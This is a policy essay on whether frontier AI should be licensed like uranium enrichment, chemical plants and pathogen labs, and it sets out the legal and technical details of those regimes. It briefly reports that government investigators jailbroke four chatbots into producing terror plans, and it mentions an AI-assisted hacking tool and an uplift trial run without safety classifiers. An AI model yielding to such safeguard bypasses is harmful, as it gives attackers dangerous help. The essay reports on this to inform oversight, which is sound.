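# Licensing Advanced AI as a High-Hazard Activity

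## What it means to license a dangerous activity, and what is proposed for AI

A licence is government permission required to begin or continue an activity. The government can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Many licences, such as those for barbers and broadcasters, cover activities where mostly little is at stake. The licences discussed here are part of high-hazard regulation, which covers activities whose rare accidents can kill many people and requires operators to show in advance that the danger is under control. For example, a company that wants to run a nuclear power station must file a safety analysis, and it may not start the reactor until the regulator accepts that analysis.

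Since 2023, some lawmakers, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed similar licensing for the most capable AI systems. No American statute provides for it yet. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the heads of the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, consisting largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

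### Who acts first, and who can say no

Several legal tools resemble licensing, but they differ in who has to act first and who can block the activity before it starts.

A company that needs a licence must apply before it starts the activity, and an official can refuse. If the official does nothing, the activity cannot begin, so delay and doubt count against the applicant. This makes licensing attractive for dangerous activities, but it is also the main complaint when the activity is harmless. Some licences go by other names. The US Food and Drug Administration "approves" drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration "certifies" aircraft designs, but both are licences in the sense used here, because the drug cannot lawfully be sold, or the airliner carry passengers, without the agency's consent.

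Registration also requires a company to act first, but the company only gives its name and some details, and no one can reject it. New York began registering large AI developers in November 2026, which gives the state a list of companies to watch. According to the newsletter AI Policy Daily, in *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January.

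The same New York law obliges those companies to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These are disclosure requirements, which means a company must tell the public or the government what it does and what has gone wrong. A company can be penalized for failing to disclose or for making false statements, but no official has to approve what it says, so a developer that published a weak plan and followed it would generally comply with a law of this type. California's Senate Bill 53, which passed in 2025, is the best-known American example, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way the state carries it out to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

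In an audit, an outsider checks a company's conduct against a standard and gives an opinion. The company must give the auditor access, but the law determines whether a bad opinion can stop the company from acting. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal of October 2026 shows how close auditing can come to licensing. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before they release a covered model. If a failed audit blocks the release, the auditor is doing a licensing agency's job, but if the failure is only recorded, the developer may release the model anyway.

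Under liability law, an injured person sues after the harm has happened, and a court decides what the company owes. Nobody can refuse the company permission beforehand. When liability prevents harm, it does so because companies fear having to pay damages. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat's draft legislation of October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

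A power to order a shutdown lets the government stop a system, but it is not a licence either, because the system keeps running unless the government acts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would have companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or stop a system.

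Even where the government can refuse permission in advance, it may do so under rules or at its own discretion. De Mooy (2026) makes this distinction in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* when discussing the White House's secret scheme for reviewing new models. She describes a governance process as having published thresholds, fixed timelines, legible outcomes and someone accountable for them, whereas discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. The US government has already used discretionary power. In June 2026, an export control order took two of Anthropic's models offline for eighteen days according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), or nineteen according to De Mooy.

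### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A model that led the field in 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026, so a rule about frontier models has to change over time. Today's frontier models grew out of programs that predict text, and they now write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

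Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, until the output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per internal number for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion internal numbers and 17 trillion tokens of text then needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips about a month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP together with tests of company size to define which developers its proposed rules should cover, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules,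 new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

A model's weights are its internal numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A copy is a file of perhaps a terabyte or two for a model with a trillion weights, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Regulators can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied, so requiring permission to release an open-weight model is only effective if developers must get it before the release.

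A government could require permission at more than one point in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, when the company trains and tests a model in isolated computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and reports that it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This process has most of the parts of a licensing system, but OpenAI is both the applicant and the licensing authority. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, but this oversight is also internal.

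### The proposal since 2023

OpenAI itself made an early proposal for government licensing of AI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability, with power to revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Jason Matheny, president of the research institute RAND, also called for a licensing regime in Senate testimony that year. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Licensed developers would have had to manage risks, test their models before release and report harmful incidents. Congress never enacted the framework. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent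 the building of superintelligent AI, went further in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. It proposed that a national regulator license large computing facilities as well as the training of the most capable models.

The idea returned in 2026 from several directions. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic used its June framework to ask the government to block or discourage the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced five principles for legislation. Under these principles, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative site, a company would have to assess the risks before it trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. This veto falls a little short of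 a licence because a model may go ahead unless the government blocks it, but the compulsory assessment beforehand makes the difference small.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, wants to prohibit companies from releasing new models without proof of safeguards against their use in planning violence or terrorist attacks, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out one pending bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime.

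*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document that appeared in November, makes the comparison with older hazards most plainly. Its stated aim is to treat AI as America treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems: "the more dangerous it is, the tighter the controls". The framework has three parts.

The first is a hazard scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires. The scale is modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels for laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and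 publish it within six months.

Teams of federal examiners would also work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and review the safeguards while the models are being built. They would have full access to facilities and models to test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. The precedents are federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories. The examiners would deal only with national security, leaving content moderation and business decisions to the company.

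The last part concerns liability and applies only to defence. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before deployment, and contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. A company that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented its system could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. The stated reason is that legal protections written for conventional weapons can shield AI companies even from the consequences of risks they should have foreseen.

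American law forbids a company to hold significant quantities of nuclear material without a licence. The framework adopts the grading and inspection that accompany such a licence, but not the licence itself. As written, it gives examiners no express power to forbid the release of a civilian model whose safeguards they find inadequate. Only the military part sets a clear test in advance. The document is probably best read as a sketch of what a licensing authority would need, including a grading scale and on-site inspectors, though it does not propose creating one.

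### Six conditions

Whether AI ought to have such an authority depends on more than how dangerous it is. Licensing has worked for certain hazards because they had certain features, and the comparison with them holds only so far as AI shares those features. The argument for licensing needs six things to be true:

1. The possible harm is too large to leave to compensation afterwards.
2. Lawmakers can define the dangerous thing.
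3. A developer can show in advance that its system is safe.
4. Inspectors can check the work.
5. No lighter tool does as well at lower cost.
6. A government can enact the regime and keep it.

The usual remedy for harm is compensation, but it fails when the harm is too large. A court can make a company pay for a warehouse it burnt down, but after a man-made pandemic the damages would exceed everything the company owned, and many of the victims would be dead. Because its losses stop at bankruptcy, a company also has too little reason to guard against harms greater than it could pay for.

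A licensing law has to define the activity clearly enough for a company to know whether it needs a licence before it spends money on it. This is easier for uranium because a laboratory can measure enrichment as a percentage. For AI, the possible criteria are training compute, company size and the results of tests on the finished model, but a developer cannot have test results until it has trained a model.

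Proof of safety looks like the hardest of the six. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the law lets a nuclear plant run only if its mechanisms are deeply understood and it has enough redundancy that even several unprecedented failures at once are often recoverable. MIRI judges that AI companies' own safety frameworks fail in places to meet even basic standards of risk management. Hassan's proposal draws on a study by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, whose four undercover investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used AI models, each within about twelve hours. A test like that can disprove a claim of safety, but a test that would prove one is much harder to design.

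If no developer can show that its system is safe enough to license, the licensing authority can either refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or approve some on thin evidence, which gives official endorsement to a guess. Some supporters of licensing would be content with a ban. That position is coherent but needs a separate justification, because a nuclear regulator is meant to let safe plants run as well as stop unsafe ones.

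Opinions differ on how well advanced AI can be inspected. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. Both can be right, since an inspector may be able to establish what a company did and how well it guards the model's weights without being able to predict how the model will behave next month.

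The fifth condition compares licensing with the alternatives, so the danger alone, however great, cannot settle whether it is met. Registration, disclosure, audit and liability might together achieve most of what a licence would, with less delay and less protection for established companies. Hot Air raises this kind of objection to Amodei's principles, alleging that the rules would rely on a network of institutions tied to Anthropic and its backers. An interested party can still be correct about the danger, but weighing the drawbacks of licensing includes considering who the examiners are and who pays them.

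If one administration orders companies to get permission and the next drops the requirement, the protection is short-lived and companies cannot plan around it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a licensing bill would ordinarily need the signature of Trump, who has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP.

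## How uranium enrichment, chemical plants and pathogen laboratories are regulated

Among existing high-hazard laws, the American rules on uranium enrichment come closest to what supporters of AI licensing want. A company needs permission before it builds an enrichment plant, and government inspectors must check the plant before it runs. European chemical law, the American rules on dangerous pathogens and the British nuclear site licence impose a similar degree of control in other ways, not all of which involve a licence.

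### Uranium enrichment in the United States

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by passing uranium hexafluoride gas through long chains of centrifuges, called cascades. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Similar centrifuges can make either, so the government regulates the plant as well as its product.

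The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licences under Part 70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material*. No one may hold special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, without a licence. General licences cover some low-risk cases, such as the tiny plutonium sources that laboratories use to calibrate radiation detectors, but a company that wants to enrich uranium has to apply for its own licence.

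The applicant names its principal officers and discloses any foreign control. It states how much material it will hold, in what chemical form and at what enrichment, and shows that its staff are trained to handle it. It also submits plans for guarding classified equipment, responding to emergencies and paying to dismantle the plant, and it must arrange liability insurance. Local emergency services get 60 days to comment on the emergency plan before the applicant submits it to the NRC.

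The NRC approves the application if it finds the staff qualified and the equipment and procedures adequate to protect health and minimize danger to life or property. It must refuse a licence that would harm national security or create an unreasonable risk to public health. It may also refuse if the company starts building before the NRC has finished its environmental review.

Enrichment plants also need a formal hearing. In 1990, Congress replaced the earlier two-part licence with a single one, as James Taylor explained in *Final Rule Entitled "Uranium Enrichment Regulations"*, a memorandum to the NRC's commissioners. Under the U.S. Code's *Licensing of uranium enrichment facilities*, the NRC must hold one hearing on the record and reach a decision before it issues the licence. After that, the company needs only an inspection before it can operate the plant.

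Hearings in NRC cases have often taken years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). A new rule covers contested cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. It sets a schedule of about 18 months for the most complex cases, including those for certain enrichment plants, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In October the NRC's final environmental review backed a licence for a laser enrichment plant at Paducah, and Silex, a company involved in the project, expects the licence early in 2027.

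### Making an accident "highly unlikely"

Most of the technical work goes into the integrated safety analysis. A team that includes specialists in criticality, radiation, fire and chemical safety examines each process and lists what could go wrong, from an equipment fault to an earthquake. The team estimates the likelihood and consequences of each accident sequence, then identifies the equipment and procedures that prevent the accident or limit the damage. The NRC calls this equipment and these procedures "items relied on for safety".

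Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance requirements*, an accident is high-consequence if it gives a worker a radiation dose of 1 sievert, enough to cause radiation sickness, or gives someone outside the plant's controlled area 0.25 sievert. An accident is also high-consequence if someone outside takes in 30 milligrams of soluble uranium, or if a chemical release could kill a worker or do lasting harm to people outside. The operator must add controls until each such accident is "highly unlikely" or its consequences fall below these levels. Intermediate accidents, with lower doses, need only be "unlikely".

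The regulation does not define "highly unlikely" or "unlikely" numerically. The applicant supplies the definitions it used, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews them with the rest of the analysis. NRC guidance describes one acceptable method, in which "highly unlikely" means less than 1 in 100,000 per event per year and "unlikely" means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a heater for cylinders of uranium hexafluoride sticks on about once in ten years. A temperature cut-out should switch it off, but fails one time in 100. A separate pressure switch fails one time in 1,000. The chance that a cylinder overheats and bursts in a given year is then 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is well within the limit. But this multiplication is valid only if the two devices fail independently. If both depend on a power supply that is dead one time in 100, the chance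 rises to about 1 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit. The operator therefore has to account for common causes of failure. Engineers can do these calculations because they have records of thousands of earlier failures of similar heaters and switches.

The limit applies to each possible accident separately. A plant with 200 possible high-consequence accidents, each just inside the limit, would have one about every 500 years on average.

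A separate rule covers accidental chain reactions, which can give off a lethal burst of radiation. The NRC generally treats more than 700 grams of uranium-235 as a critical mass, enough to start a chain reaction under the wrong conditions. Every process must stay short of a chain reaction in normal conditions and in any credible abnormal ones. Designers of new plants must also follow the double contingency principle, under which such an accident is possible only if at least two unlikely, independent changes happen at the same time.

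### How quantity and enrichment set the security category

The safety analysis deals with accidents. Protection against theft depends on how much material a site holds and how enriched it is. Part 70 has three security categories for uranium, based on the weight of uranium-235 in it:

| Enrichment | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | More than 15 g, up to 1,000 g | More than 1,000 g, under 5,000 g | 5,000 g or more |
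| 10% to under 20% | More than 1,000 g, under 10,000 g | 10,000 g or more | Does not apply |
| Above natural, under 10% | 10,000 g or more | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A fuel plant with 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent holds a tonne of uranium-235 but is still in Category III, because a thief would need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from this uranium. A site with six kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent is in Category I, even though it holds only 5.4 kilograms of uranium-235.

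Plutonium and uranium-233 count for more, since a bomb needs less of them. The threshold for Category I is a "formula quantity", 5,000 grams or more by this formula:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

The formula includes uranium-235 only if the uranium is enriched to 20 per cent or more. A site with either 3,500 grams of such uranium-235 or 700 grams of plutonium would be in Category II. A site with both counts as having 3,500 + 2.5 × 700 = 5,250 grams, which puts it in Category I. A Category I site needs a contingency plan for threats, theft and sabotage as well as a physical security plan, and its shipments may need armed escorts or a specially designed truck. Sites in lower categories have fewer or less strict duties.

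Guards may not notice an employee who takes a little material each week, so the operator must also keep accounts of the material. This duty generally begins at one "effective kilogram". For enriched uranium, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. A tonne of uranium at 5 per cent is 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90 per cent is 810. For five formula kilograms or more, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* requires an accounting system that the NRC has approved and that leads to prompt investigation of anomalies. The operator may not weaken the system without the NRC's prior consent.

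### Starting, inspecting and stopping the plant

Even with a licence, a company can't start a new enrichment plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has inspected it and verified that the company built it as the licence requires. The National Enrichment Facility in New Mexico, which belongs to the European company Urenco, got permission to begin commercial operations in June 2010 (Dalton, 2010), but no module could receive uranium hexafluoride until the NRC had checked that it was ready. The NRC authorized one cascade in November 2011, an autoclave and a second cascade in December, another cascade in January and three more in March (NRC, 2012).

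Inspections continue once a plant is running. At sites that make or process reactor fuel, the operator must give NRC inspectors a rent-free office if they request one, with a suggested size of 250 square feet, where nobody can watch or overhear them. Inspectors have the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. If the operator discovers an accidental chain reaction, it must telephone the NRC within an hour. For various other failures, it must call within a day and send a written report within 30 days. The report must state whether the safety analysis had identified the event, so the NRC can judge how good the analysis was.

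Operators may alter a plant without permission if the change creates no new type of serious accident, uses no technology that is new to them and removes no listed safety item without an equivalent replacement. For any other change, they must apply to amend the licence.

The NRC can suspend, modify or revoke a licence if the operator made a material false statement or broke the rules. It can also do so if new facts emerge that would have justified refusing the original licence, so a company that has followed the rules may still have to stop operating. Normally the NRC must first give the operator written notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. After revoking a licence, it may take the nuclear material away.

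If a plant already meets the required level of safety, the NRC can order further improvements only when they would substantially increase protection and justify their cost. An AI licensing authority would find it harder to shield operators from rising demands if standards had to change every few months, because each change would affect companies that had already complied.

### Chemical plants in the European Union

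An enrichment plant handles a few closely related materials, but a chemical site may hold dozens of substances that are dangerous in different ways. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, deals with this by listing named substances and hazard categories, each with two thresholds in tonnes. A site that reaches the lower threshold for any of them is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the higher threshold is an upper-tier establishment. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia, and 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes for phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

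What counts is the largest quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. Without a further rule, an operator could keep many substances just below their thresholds and stay outside the law. The directive therefore has a summation rule, under which the operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on site and Q is the threshold for that substance. The operator calculates the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the law applies if any of the three sums is 1 or more.

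A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia is below the lower-tier threshold for each gas. Both gases are toxic to breathe, so both count towards the health sum. With the lower-tier thresholds the sum is 6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which brings the site under the directive. With the upper-tier thresholds it is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, so the site is in the lower tier.

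The nuclear formula works in the same way. Dividing it by 5,000 grams turns the amount of each material into a fraction of its threshold, which is 5,000 grams for uranium-235 and 2,000 grams for plutonium or uranium-233. A site enters Category I when the fractions add up to 1. Both rules can put unlike dangers on a common scale because somebody has decided how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another.

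An operator may leave a substance out of the calculation if it has no more than 2 per cent of the threshold (200 kilograms for chlorine) and keeps the substance where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. People can still disagree about how to apply a limit in tonnes, and a question-and-answer document from the European Commission (2016) has entries on mixtures, petroleum products, the physical state of substances and the 2 per cent rule itself.

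All operators under the directive must notify the authorities of what they hold and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also write a safety report, which the authorities examine, and an emergency plan. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. The authorities must prohibit a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient. They must also consider the distance between hazardous sites and housing when they plan land use.

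National authorities must tell the Commission about serious accidents, including any fire, explosion or accidental discharge that involves at least 5 per cent of the upper-tier quantity. For chlorine, that 5 per cent is 1.25 tonnes. An accident that kills someone must be reported whatever the quantity involved.

Seveso III is not strictly a licensing law. A lower-tier operator must notify the authorities and take precautions, but the directive does not require anyone to approve its plans before it begins. It may still need permits under other laws. The upper tier, which covers sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, is closer to licensing because the authorities review the safety report and can prohibit operation.

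### Pathogen laboratories

The US Departments of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture keep a list of select agents, which are organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The list has several dozen entries, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. A laboratory must register before it holds any of them, and staff must pass an FBI security check before they have access. Officials can refuse or revoke the registration, so it is a licence in the sense used here.

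The rules allow researchers to keep small amounts of toxins without registration, such as up to a milligram of botulinum toxin. Most living agents have no such allowance, because a laboratory can grow any amount from a few cells.

A list is easy to apply, but a newly discovered or engineered organism may be outside the rules until the agencies add it. They must review the list at least every two years. In 2021 they added viruses that combine parts of the original SARS virus with parts of the one that causes Covid-19.

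Biosafety levels grade the precautions in the laboratory. At level 1, for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, staff need little more than an open bench, a sink and safe working habits. At level 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, they work with sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply. The Centers for Disease Control and the National Institutes of Health publish the levels as advice. But laboratories with select agents must by law write a biosafety plan that matches the risk, and the published levels are the usual guide to what it should contain.

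### British nuclear sites

In Britain a company needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation to build or run a nuclear power station or most other major nuclear plants. The licence is for a named site and comes with 36 standard conditions. Most of these require the company to make and follow adequate arrangements for a particular subject, such as training, maintenance or emergencies. The company decides what the arrangements should be, though the regulator can reject them.

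The company must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting. It derives the plant's operating limits from the safety case and reviews the case periodically. British law also requires the company to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a fixed limit isn't enough if a further precaution would be worth its cost. The regulator can direct the company to shut down a plant or process.

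This approach suits unfamiliar designs because the government needn't write a detailed rule for each type of reactor before a company can propose one. But it demands a great deal of inspectors, because judging a safety case means finding flaws in an argument that the company's own engineers thought was sound, which is harder than checking a list for missing items.

### What the regimes took from accidents

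Seveso III takes its name from an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in July 1976. The first European directive followed in 1982. Later disasters also shaped the rules, and the directive's list now has separate entries for several of the substances involved. The threshold is one kilogram for the dioxin group and 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, which killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984. In 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at a factory in Toulouse and killed about thirty people. Lawmakers then tightened the rules for that substance, including rejected material that no longer meets its specification, which now has a lower threshold of 10 tonnes.

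Other parts of the list have hardly changed. The amended version of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), which Seveso III replaced, already set chlorine thresholds of 10 and 25 tonnes. The current rules took effect in June 2015, 39 years after the accident at Seveso.

Part 70 of the American nuclear rules dates from February 1956, before the country had a large commercial nuclear power station. Lawmakers already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what the material could do. The requirement for an integrated safety analysis came much later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to re-examine its safety rules for fuel plants after one in Wilmington, North Carolina, came close to an accidental chain reaction in 1991. The NRC (2000) published the final rule nine years later, and existing plants generally had until October 2004 to complete their analyses. The requirement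 therefore took about thirteen years to put into practice, in an industry that the government had licensed since the 1950s.

Britain introduced licensing sooner after its accident. A reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire in October 1957, and Parliament passed the first licensing act in 1959. Crime shaped the select agent rules more than accidents did. In 1995 an American obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and the next year Congress ordered controls on shipments. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession in 2002. In 2015 a US Army laboratory was found to have been sending other laboratories live anthrax that it believed was dead, and in 2017 the government responded to the accident by tightening the rules for proving that a sample is harmless.

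A legislature can evidently start requiring permission for an activity within a year or two of a shock, but learning what to demand of applicants takes much longer. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, describe the systems that keep today's reactors safe as "decades in the making". These systems include trial and error across the industry, shared information, training and models of how reactors fail. Many of the rules came from the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Fukushima accident happened despite the industry's long experience, and decisions made before construction about the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators contributed to its severity.

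Regulators also revise the rules when nothing has gone wrong. In June 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its licensing of nuclear materials and fuel plants to speed up the development of advanced fuels (Edwards 2026, *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment*). The changes were still a proposal in late October (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

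### Six shared features

Some of these regimes require a licence for everything they cover and others only for part of it, but they have six features in common:

- The law lists the hazard by name or type.
- A measurable threshold shows whether the law applies.
- The hazard is at a known site.
- The operator has a duty to show that it is controlling the danger.
- Inspectors can enter and check.
- An authority can stop the work.

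The threshold is usually a weight, sometimes combined with a concentration. For a living pathogen, any amount meets the threshold, and a laboratory can test for it. British nuclear licensing depends more on the type of plant than on a quantity, but a reactor is easy to recognize.

These features also depend on one another. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder and sample its contents only if they know where it is. The duty to show safety is workable when engineers know how the equipment fails, but much less so for a new process with no history. The power to stop the work is effective partly because the dangerous material stays in place, so the NRC can collect the uranium when it revokes a licence.

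## Whether the harm is large enough to require permission in advance

Most dangerous products, such as ladders, are sold without a licence, and the fear of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to make them safe. The first condition for licensing AI is that this arrangement would fail for frontier models. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

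### Shavell's factors applied to a frontier developer

Liability works best when the company understands the risk better than the government does. A company that expects to pay for accidents can use what it knows to choose precautions, whereas a less informed regulator may require the wrong ones. Frontier developers know more about their models, which they can study for months before anyone outside sees them. But intelligence and defence agencies know things about weapons and hostile hackers that a software company doesn't, and developers can't always make their models behave as intended. In 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of four chatbots. The GAO's Kevin Walsh said the products were "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans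 in test* (2026). What developers know about their models is still a reason to prefer liability, but a weaker one than it would be for a ladder maker.

Regulation has the advantage for at least the largest harms, because the company responsible might be unable to pay for them. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. American agencies generally value a prevented death at more than $10 million. Even at $10 million each, 200,000 deaths would cost as much as the company is worth. The money would run out sooner than that, because the valuation rests on future profits that would probably vanish after such a disaster. The company has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 per cent of which it can't cancel.

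When a disaster would cost more than a company could pay, the company may have no financial reason to take precautions that are well worth their cost to society. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $20 billion to society, but a company with only $2 trillion to lose saves an expected $2 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. Shavell discusses this as the "judgment-proof problem" in a later survey of accident law. The problem doesn't arise for smaller harms. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate, and a company worth $2 trillion could pay that.

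Victims may not be able to sue at all. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free hacking tool that has no AI model of its own and works with models from many companies. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that ARTEX users mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. A bank whose customer data is stolen this way may never learn which model the thieves used, and if the developer is in China, an American judgment may be hard to enforce. A pandemic could be even harder to trace; scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from.

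Liability usually costs less to administer than licensing, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year. The difference is probably small for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies train such models.

For a catastrophe, two of the four factors clearly favour regulation. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. But he did not think regulation should replace liability. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that regulators make mistakes because their information is imperfect, and that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone.

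Shavell's argument also doesn't justify requiring a licence. He counts any rule that applies before harm occurs as safety regulation, including a speed limit, which doesn't require drivers to ask permission for each journey. Justifying a licence takes the further premise that a violation could do irreparable harm before an inspector noticed it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model could do such harm. The premise is weaker for selling access to the same model, because the company can withdraw the service, though perhaps not quickly enough.

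All this assumes that a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers have tested that assumption most carefully in biology and hacking.

### Help with making a virus

One of the worst harms people fear from current models is a pandemic started with AI's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI gives beginners the laboratory skills this would take. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

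The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells and that isn't known to cause disease. Success required growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did all three (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains (P = 0.759).

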